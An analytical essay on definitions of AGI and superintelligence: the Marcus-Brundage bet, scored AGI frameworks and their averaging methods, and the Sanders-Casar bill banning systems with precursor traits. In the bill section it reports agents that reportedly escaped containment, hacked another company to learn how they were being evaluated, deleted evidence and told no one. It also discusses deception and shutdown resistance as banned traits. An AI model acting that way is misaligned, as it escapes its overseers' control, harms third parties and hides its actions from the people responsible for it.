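If the judges had to decide using the evidence from late 2026, the winner would depend on the threshold and on how strictly they read the tasks.

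| Tasks the judges accept | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 8 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in Marcus's count | Marcus | Marcus | Marcus |
| Four: novels, games, code and proofs | Marcus | Marcus | Marcus |
| Seven: everything below prize level | Brundage | Marcus | Marcus |
| Eight: those seven and the Riemann proof as a discovery | Brundage | Brundage | Marcus |

If the threshold were ten, Marcus would win on any reasonable reading, because AI has shown no sign of writing prize-level books or screenplays. At the actual threshold of eight, Brundage would need every doubtful task to be judged in his favour. At five, the bet would be close, because he would need only one of films, biographies or legal briefs besides the four tasks with the best evidence.

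AI has another year to improve. To show how much the threshold affects a forecast, I use invented figures and suppose that by the end of 2027 AI has a 0.9 chance of being able to do each of the seven ordinary, expert and proof tasks, and a 0.3 chance for each prize-level task. The table gives Brundage's chance of winning both if the tasks are independent and if AI masters them in a fixed order, with the prize-level tasks last.

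| Tasks needed | Independent | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Lowering the threshold from eight to seven nearly doubles his chance in one case and triples it in the other. In the fixed-order case, lowering it from seven to five or raising it from eight to ten makes no difference. The threshold matters most where the list moves from one level of difficulty to the next, which is where Marcus and Brundage set it.

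Real forecasts show a similar contrast, though they differ in date as well as threshold. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Metaculus also showed a 96% chance that AI would reach more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* listed a market with a 28% chance that AI would achieve more than four of the bet's ten tasks in 2025. All of these forecasts are now too old to be a good guide to the result.

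### What a win for either side would show

Marcus and Brundage agree that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in artificial general intelligence. That seems right if a few adaptable systems do the work, since they would have to reach prize level in at least one field and complete at least five of the other seven tasks, which range from games to law. The evidence would be weaker if each task needed its own specialised system. The list also excludes physical work, so success would not show whether AI could do a plumber's job.

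We would learn much less from a win for Marcus. If AI could follow films, write sound legal briefs and reliable software, and convert any proof, but couldn't produce work worthy of a major prize, Brundage would still lose. A reader of the bet objected that the prize-level tasks go beyond AGI and verge on superintelligence. gleem doubts that most people would find even the first four tasks as easy as Marcus expects. Marcus and Brundage do not say that completing fewer than eight tasks would mean AGI had not arrived, but people may well report the result that way.

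The 2022 bet's threshold was so low that reaching it proved little, though failing to reach it would have been informative. The 2027 threshold is so high that only reaching it would be strong evidence. Marcus would win whether AI could do two of the tasks or seven, and those results would support very different conclusions about how general AI had become. The judges' verdicts on individual tasks will therefore be more useful to a forecaster than who wins.

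## A scored definition of AGI, and what averaging hides

Marcus is also one of the 33 people who wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The paper gives a system a percentage score instead of counting the tasks it can do. A system can earn up to 10 points in each of ten domains, and a total of 100% means that it is AGI.

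The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. The definition covers abilities that educated people commonly have and leaves out professional expertise and physical skills.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
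|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out hidden rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, searching a complex image |
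| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, moving a pointer |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Three of the domains concern memory. Working memory holds information during a task. Storage is the ability to learn something new and keep it, such as the plot of a film the user showed the system last weekend. Retrieval is the ability to recall what the system already knows without making things up.

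The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5's total. Its summary table lists 5 points for working memory and a total of 58%. But the detailed scores for working memory add up to 4, which makes the total 57%, the figure in the paper's discussion and on Hendrycks and colleagues' website.

Anyone can grade a system on this framework, because it consists of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train systems specifically for the test, but two graders may reach different totals. The total can also depend on the mode in which they run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode and note that it often takes a long time to answer in "thinking" mode. A grader who used a slow mode for the reasoning tasks and a fast one for the speed tests would in effect be combining the scores of two different systems.

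### An average that ends as an all-of condition

The total is an average, but no domain can contribute more than 10 points to it. A system that knew every recorded fact would get the same 10 points for general knowledge as a very well-read person. A system can reach 100% only by getting full marks in all ten domains, so the milestone is an all-of condition even though the score is an average.

The "all" requirement also applies within each domain. The ten domain scores are sums of 47 smaller scores, worth between 1 and 6 points each, and a total of 100% requires full marks on every one. GPT-5 got full marks on 21, part marks on 8 and nothing on 18. It got full marks in two domains, so it would have met a milestone that required full marks in any one of the ten, while GPT-4 would not have.

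The scored definition is stricter than the one-sentence version. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, perhaps because they can't keep a beat or have forgotten their calculus.

An average below 100% can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They say it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

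### One formula for any, all and average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that publishing the ten scores is not enough and that the total itself should penalise imbalance. He replaces the ordinary average with a *power mean*:

Mₚ = [ (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

where n is the number of domains, sᵢ the score in domain i, and p an exponent that sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. To calculate it, raise each score to the power p, average the results, and undo the power at the end. When p is 0 the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the value it approaches, the geometric mean. For ten scores, this is the tenth root of their product.

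Lowering p gives the low scores more influence. The table shows this for an imaginary system with two scores, 100% and 25%, and for the two GPT models.

| Exponent p | What the mean becomes | Scores of 100% and 25% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | The strongest domain | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | The ordinary average | 62.5% | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | | 56% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | The geometric mean | 50% | 0% | 16% |
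| −1 | The harmonic mean | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| −∞ | The weakest domain | 25% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's average is 58% here because Fourati took the 5 points for working memory from the summary table. He uses exponents of 1 or lower, but the formula also works for exponents above 1. At plus infinity only the strongest domain counts, as in an any-of definition, and at minus infinity only the weakest counts, as in an all-of definition. No exponent gives an "eight of ten" rule, which would depend on the third-lowest score.

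Fourati averages the result over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives an integrated score of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

Hendrycks and colleagues and Fourati would declare AGI on the same day, despite the gap between 58% and 24%. No domain can score more than 100%, so the power mean with any exponent below plus infinity reaches 100% only when every domain does. The gap is in how far they judge a system to be from AGI before then.

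The exponent can affect the date if a forecaster sets the threshold below 100%. The next table shows the lowest score that a system with full marks in nine domains could have in the tenth and still reach the threshold.

| Threshold | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 47% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

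With a threshold of 90%, the ordinary average allows a complete failure in one domain, and the other two means don't. At 95% the three means set fairly similar requirements, and at 99% the requirements are almost the same. Anyone worried about hidden gaps can therefore raise the threshold instead of changing the formula.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a threshold of 95%. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, thinks there is an even chance that a company will publicly release a model with a higher score than that before 2029, and puts the chance at 80% for a release before 2031. Such a model would need more than half the marks for memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, so his forecast depends heavily on progress in memory. The model could still score zero on four of the one-point abilities, such as keeping a rhythm or moving a pointer quickly.

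### When one score is zero

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a zero in one domain makes the mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable level of competence. That constant has a large effect on the result.

The table recalculates GPT-5's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, using the original domain figures, which total 57%. It varies only the number that replaces the zero for memory storage.

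| Value used instead of zero | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Integrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 57% | 24% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 39% | 9% | 36% |

No memory test could distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of one ten-thousandth, yet the geometric mean is 15% with the first and 24% with the second. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati's formula is written for scores from 0 to 100, where one millionth is a hundred times smaller relative to full marks than on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula as written would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%, so he must have calculated the 16% on the 0-to-1 scale.

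The integrated score is steadier, but it still rises by half when the constant goes from one millionth to one hundredth, while the ordinary average barely changes.

Small changes to the list have a similar effect. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for memory, the average of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval, and would have had no zeros. Its ordinary average, taken over nine domains, would have risen only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 15% to 54%.

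A real improvement in the weakest domain would also make the geometric mean jump. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its average would rise from 58% to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. He regards this sensitivity as a strength, since it rewards work on the most neglected ability. It is a nuisance for forecasters, because the score would hardly move for years and then more than triple after one advance.

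The constant doesn't matter when a system has no zeros, as in Fourati's other example, which uses 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. That model scores higher than three others at every exponent, with an integrated score of 67%. The order of the other three changes with the exponent. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%), but a lower geometric mean (39.7% against 42.3%) and a much lower harmonic mean (10.8% against 16.8%).

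Part of the last gap comes from a set of very hard contest problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6%, its harmonic mean would have been 14.2%. A stricter mean is therefore most sensitive to scores on tests where the model fails almost every question, which are also the scores that luck influences most.

Fourati offers some outside support for his measure. GPT-5 solved about 10% or 18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to its integrated score of 24% than to its average of 58%. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a system solves doesn't measure its share of human ability. A system could solve all of them and still be unable to remember them the next day. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 has since passed 90%.

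### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

The argument against letting strong abilities offset weak ones is that abilities depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. Their score adds abilities together, which doesn't fit that comparison well, and this mismatch is Fourati's main complaint.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about *capability contortions*, in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness and so looks more general than it is. In their main example, developers put whole codebases or long histories into the text that a model reads at the start of a task, using its working memory in place of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. Another example is giving a model a search tool to make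 up for its error-prone recall.

Contortions do get work done, however. People keep diaries and look things up, and we don't conclude that they can't remember. A company deciding whether to use an AI system cares whether the system finishes the project, not which ability it uses to remember things. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they set out to measure the mind and leave its economic value to other work.

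The grading rules don't fully settle whether searching saved notes counts as storage. One of the storage tasks is to recall what the user discussed with someone yesterday, and a model that searched its own notes might do that well. A grader who looks only at the answer would award points, but one who takes the warning about contortions seriously might not. Reynolds proposes removing the support and testing again. A model that can state a user's preferences only while the old conversation is in its context hasn't learned them.

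Fourati's evidence for interdependence comes mostly from people. Those who do well in one domain tend to do well in others, and a poor working memory can limit reasoning. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storage, so an AI's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's normally are. The argument about engines could still hold, because the mathematics tests are short and the lack of storage would matter more in a month-long research project.

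A strict rule also gives strange results for people. Someone deaf from birth might score close to zero for auditory processing and get full marks in every other domain. Few would deny that this person has general intelligence. The ordinary average gives them 90%, while the geometric mean, with Fourati's constant, gives 25%. An all-of definition would exclude them. One answer is that some domains are more essential than others, but then they shouldn't have equal weights.

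Reynolds argues that a zero for storage is worse than a zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while a system that can't retain anything can't build on experience. He suggests weighting each domain partly by how closely it tracks general intelligence in people and partly by how much other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% each for general knowledge and mathematics, and 6% for speed.

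These weights don't fit Reynolds's argument. Storage gets only 7%, less than under equal weighting, and GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64% because the new weights favour the text-based domains in which it was already strong. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and recommends reporting both totals, but the example shows how hard it is to fix a hidden gap by adjusting weights. When the total is an average, a system that fails completely in a domain loses only that domain's weight.

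An average has one clear advantage: it rises when any domain improves. A score equal to the weakest domain would have been zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 was plainly better. Fourati accepts this and rejects the strictest versions of his own formula as too punishing. Forecasters can reasonably use the average to track progress, but the lowest domain scores are a better guide to when a system will reach 100%.

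### Human abilities as a checklist for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of domains from a theory of human intelligence because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. One advantage is that nobody picked the list to suit current AI. An AI developer writing the list might have left out musical judgement and reaction time.

But the theory describes how people differ. Psychologists identify a domain when some people are good at a group of tests and others are bad at them. The method can miss an ability that nearly everyone has, because it produces no such differences. One example may be giving the same answer to an easy question every time. The framework has no separate domain for this consistency, and *Humanity's First Exam* found that leading models were not fully reliable on easy questions.

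Reynolds raises a related problem. Hendrycks and colleagues test a system once, but its scores may change over time. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% for reasoning today and 30% on similar problems a day later, after the session has closed, and asks which figure belongs in the total. People's scores vary too, but rarely by that much, so the question can usually be ignored when testing them. Reynolds would test again after delays and changes in conditions, and check whether the model's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern. His index for this uses a correlation, so a model that lost half its marks in every domain would keep the same pattern and get a perfect result. The index would therefore need to be read alongside the scores.

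A test score may also mean something different for an AI than for a person. A person who passes a short arithmetic test can nearly always do other arithmetic, but a model may pass because it was trained on almost identical questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to counter this, and they treat good results on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures.

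Scores are also averaged within each domain. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, including all 4 of the 10 points that are for speech recognition, but got nothing for rhythm, music or distinguishing speech sounds. For reasoning, where it scored 70%, Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 19% if the smaller abilities keep their weights and 5% if they count equally. Those figures again depend on his constant, but they show that a respectable domain score can include a complete failure.

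### What holds the total down in 2026

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of a full score, and results on other tests give a rough idea of which of those points newer models have gained.

| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacked |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Working memory | 6 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 |
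| Visual processing | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 |
| General knowledge | 1 |

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except storage. They pointed out that scores on a test of spatial reasoning had risen from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5, compared with 88.9% for people. They also thought poor vision explained most of the missing points for reasoning. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle than when given the image.

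Reasoning has probably improved the most. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which the framework tests with a card-sorting game whose rules the player has to infer from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability, and GPT-6 Astra learned its games in fewer moves than people usually need. It also wrote its own software libraries while playing, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. But adaptation is worth only 1 point, so a large advance on ARC-AGI-3 would barely change the total.

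Vision is still a weakness, since poor vision caused most of the leading models' errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. GPT-5 lost 6 points in the visual domain and another 3 outside it, for visual working memory.

GPT-5 lost another 4 points for inventing facts, and progress on this problem has been uneven. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on Artificial Analysis's (2026) test of factual knowledge, but it did worse than other leading models on hallucination. Six months earlier, Khoja and Hiscott had reported that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of questions in one test, while Anthropic's models did so far less often. The total score for 2026 could therefore depend on which company's model was graded.

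Speed gets little attention, but GPT-5 lost more points on it than on any other domain except storage. It read, wrote and calculated quickly but scored zero on the other seven measures, which include reaction time and finding an object in a picture. Khoja and Hiscott expected steady improvement in speed, but developers have less reason to publish results on reaction times than on mathematics, so models may have these abilities but not have been tested on them.

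Storage is still the ability most likely to arrive last. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs in agent software, which can save notes between sessions. Forrester is less impressed by GPT-6 Astra, saying that what the model learns during a game "dies with the run". Khoja and Hiscott thought storage would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, perhaps a way for a model to keep updating itself after training.

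This matters for the claims that followed Astra's release. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Forrester agreed with them, but based its judgment on its own definition, which requires self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. It describes Astra as just over the threshold for self-learning and tool-building, and weak on collaboration.

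Forrester also criticises Marcus for answering with the ten tasks from his bet instead of the definition he had helped to write. The criticism is partly fair because the definition requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, while several tasks in the bet require work at the level of a major prize. But Astra probably doesn't meet the easier standard either. If graders don't count saved notes as memory and Astra can't retain what it learns in any other way, it can't score more than 90%.

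## A bill that bans any system with one of six traits

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that goes beyond AGI and surpasses people. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23. It has not become law, and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

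The bill uses an any-of definition, so a system with just one of the six traits would be banned. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### The list of traits

The bill bans superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The ban on deployment covers use inside the developer's own company.

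Reason describes two of the traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as an example of a dangerous ability the bill would ban.

The table gives a broad and a narrow way to read each trait. The readings are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

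| Trait | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | Does some research tasks unaided | Runs the whole process |
| Circumvent restrictions to hack into computers | Has broken into a real system | Can break into well-defended systems at will |
| Provide "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Gives any useful help | Enables a non-expert to design a working weapon |
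| Deceive humans | Can make someone believe something false | Deliberately misleads its developers |
| Modify its own functions | Rewrites the software it runs in | Retrains itself |
| Subvert shutdown commands (probably) | Keeps working after a user tells it to stop | Prevents its developer from turning it off |

A court might also treat the six traits as examples, in which case any other characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence would count too. General abilities such as planning or learning from experience could plausibly qualify. Because one trait is enough to ban a system, a longer list could make the ban apply earlier but not later.

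Accounts of the bill differ slightly on what the list does. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. But Roll Call and Reason both describe a ban on systems with the listed traits.

### How the definition of superintelligence changed

The definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system needs to meet only one. The definition's wording changed between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, sets a lower threshold than the text that Stan and Fortune describe.

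| | Summary of September 3 | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Exceeds it |
| Range | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Alternative | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

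The word "match" would have covered AGI as most people define it. Greg Brockman said that Astra might qualify as AGI, which meant it might also meet the definition Sanders and Casar published the same day. Under the later wording, a system that only equals people does not count as superintelligent.

"Most" is also more definite than "a broad range", because it makes the first part of the definition a k-of-n rule, with k just over half of n. But nobody has listed the domains, so n is unknown, and a developer could change the result by splitting or merging domains. The wording that Stan and Fortune report also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with average people or experts. A scored test such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues would not help much, because its capped scores can't show that a system exceeds people.

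These changes matter less than they seem to, because the ban is an any-of rule that covers a system if it meets either part of the definition or displays even one precursor trait. A superintelligent system would almost certainly have had at least one of the traits before it surpassed people in most domains. Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceed" means that a system meets that condition later, but by then the ban would probably already apply to it because of a trait.

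The revision also does not address the main objection in Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which responded to the announcement within hours. Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. The ban in the bill as introduced is still permanent, though the bill directs the government to seek international agreements.

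### Which traits current systems show

Hacking is the clearest case. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and broke into other companies' systems. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked the best-known victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) says that OpenAI had given the agents extremely difficult tasks and meant to keep them off the internet, but more than 1,000 of them got online and broke into another company's computers to find out how they were being evaluated.

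The same incident bears on deception. According to Sanders, the agents tried to hide what they had done by deleting evidence, and none of them told a human. Even without that incident, current systems would meet the broad reading, because a chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Any system that passed the Turing test in either Metaculus question would also have the capacity to deceive humans.

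Whether AI can modify its own functions depends on what counts as a function. The journalist Walsh (2026) reports in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that AI wrote 80% of Claude's codebase. A model that improves the software around it has the trait if that software counts. The evidence is much weaker if only the trained network counts, because leading models still seem to have trouble learning anything permanently while they work.

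The evidence on weapons is indirect. Sanders's office says that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and infers that AI could help develop biological weapons that kill tens of millions. The announcement doesn't say whether those viruses can harm people. The trait also has no stated minimum for "uplift", and even a good textbook provides some. The announcement describes agents that evaded restrictions, but none that resisted shutdown commands.

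### Reason's argument and the word "automate"

In their September press release for the bill, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so Schlangen concludes in Reason that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies already have.

The research trait is itself an "any" test, because a system meets it by either automating research or greatly accelerating it. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about "greatly". METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and a doubling may or may not count as "greatly". But "automate" has no such qualifier, and he thinks current models plainly automate research.

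They do on some readings.

| Reading of the trait | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Automates some research tasks | Yes. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs |
| Makes research twice as fast | Possibly, at Anthropic |
| Makes research ten times as fast | No sign of it |
| Automates the whole process | No. OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference |

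Under the broadest reading, the bill would have applied long before today's models, since researchers have used software for years to search automatically for good training settings. Under the narrowest, it would apply only when people no longer had to do any of the research. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which gives the sponsors some basis for the narrow reading. Their press release supports a broader reading, but a court would start from the text of the law.

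Schlangen's conclusion doesn't depend on this dispute. The bill bans any system that has even one of the traits, and the evidence on hacking is strong even if AI has automated very little research. To show that a particular model was legal, its developer would have to show that it had none of the six traits.

The sponsors may not see this as a flaw. Sanders's office quotes Casar as saying that AI models are already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. But other parts of the bill assume that some advanced AI will remain legal. According to Stan, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies could then get charters to build advanced systems. Roll Call reports that Casar doesn't want to pause all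 AI and is excited about medical breakthroughs.

If every leading model has a banned trait, the department would have few advanced systems to approve. A model could become eligible if the trait were removed, and according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. This would probably be difficult, because a model needs many of the same skills for hacking as for writing and repairing ordinary software.

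### The case for banning precursors

The bill's sponsors want to prevent superintelligence, and a rule that applies only once it exists can't do that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, defines it as AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Under this all-of definition, a system that already surpassed people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design wouldn't qualify if it was still poor at one harmless task. Anyone using the definition to prevent a catastrophe would need restrictions that start long before a system meets it.

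According to the proposal, governments should take the risk of human extinction seriously even if it is "only" 10%. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who also supports the bill and was speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

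A law that requires proof of superintelligence could also leave officials very little time to act, because developers may be slow to notice even major incidents. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* credits a similar argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also credits him with the point that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries require expert judgement.

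*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* says that other dangerous industries are already regulated this way. It argues that a ban on whatever might lead to human extinction is legally useless, because the law has to act before the harm occurs. Product safety rules and export controls impose liability for creating a risky situation, whatever the person intended. The paper also argues that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned specific precursors of a weapon.

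A list of several traits also helps when nobody knows which dangerous ability will come first. If Congress banned only systems that could help design weapons, a system that was dangerous for another reason would remain legal. A ban on systems with any of the listed traits works as long as one of those traits appears early enough.

These are good arguments for banning precursors, but they don't all support this list. The lawyer also insists on precise thresholds, because companies can satisfy the letter of a vague definition while defeating its purpose. The bill's phrases "deceive humans" and "modify its own functions" are vague. The pause has a precise threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it measures the computing used in training, not what the system can do.

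A tripwire also has to distinguish current AI from the danger it is meant to signal. If leading models already have several of the traits, the list can't separate them from later systems that are much closer to superintelligence, and the bill works as a ban on today's leading models. The sponsors could defend such a ban by arguing that companies are already losing control, but critics can accept the argument for tripwires without accepting that claim about current AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic critic, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he favours "a more measured approach".

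### Anthropic's "observed or expected" rule

According to Roll Call, Casar argues that companies shouldn't decide for themselves how much risk to take, and says that "is not how this works in any other industry". One company's rule also covers a system that meets any one of its criteria, and in one respect it applies earlier than the bill.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On November 10, 2026, in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public), Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

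The date therefore depended on the word "or". The reasons in the filing would not have been enough if the policy had required Anthropic to observe the acceleration in its current models, whether or not it also required Anthropic to expect it. The two conditions overlap somewhat, though, because a company has observed its own rate of progress. METR had published its estimate only five days earlier.

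A competent forecaster will usually expect a change before observing it, so the "expected" condition will normally be met first. The "observed" condition matters mainly when progress surprises the company. Having both gives some protection against a forecast that is too slow, but if Anthropic expects an acceleration that never comes, it will still have met the threshold.

Outsiders also can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic decides what it expects and whether that is enough, so two companies with the same models and policy could declare the threshold met a year apart. The bill's research trait refers to a capacity, which a regulator could at least try to test. But the phrase "could lead to" also requires an expectation about what a system's abilities might produce later.

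### False alarms

If Metaculus resolved a question for a system that did not qualify, some forecasters would lose points and readers would get a misleading date, but Metaculus could correct the mistake and nobody would have to stop using the system. A false alarm under Anthropic's policy might lead the company to take unnecessary precautions, while one under the bill could end a company or send someone to prison. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the ban includes possession, it might also apply to a university that had downloaded a model for research.

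A missed alarm is also worse in law than in a forecast, because a ban that applies a year late may not prevent anything, while a late resolution to a forecasting question is only a nuisance.

An any-of rule catches more dangerous systems than a rule that requires all six traits, but it also flags more harmless ones. Suppose regulators have a test for each trait, the tests' errors are independent, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems. The chance that at least one test flags a harmless system is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If a dangerous system has all six traits and each test has an 80% chance of detecting its trait, the chance that every test misses is 0.2⁶, which is less than one in 10,000. A law that required all six positive tests would hardly ever catch a harmless system, but it would catch the dangerous one only 26% of the time.

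These figures are invented, and real tests would probably not fail independently. A system that can deceive humans might hide its other abilities, so one successful deception could defeat all six tests. The any-of rule would then be less reliable than the calculation suggests, but still at least as likely as the all-of rule to catch the system.

The test results would also depend on how the traits are worded. If the law used the broad reading of "deceive humans", even a perfectly accurate test for that trait would flag ordinary chatbots.

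In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason reports that he then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this subject would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. Cutting traits from the bill's list can't make a ban apply earlier, and cutting hacking and deception would remove two of the traits that current systems most clearly show. But if the skinny bill kept the wording "automate or greatly accelerate", a court that read "automate" broadly could still apply it to the models companies use today.

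## How "human-level AI" split into separate milestones

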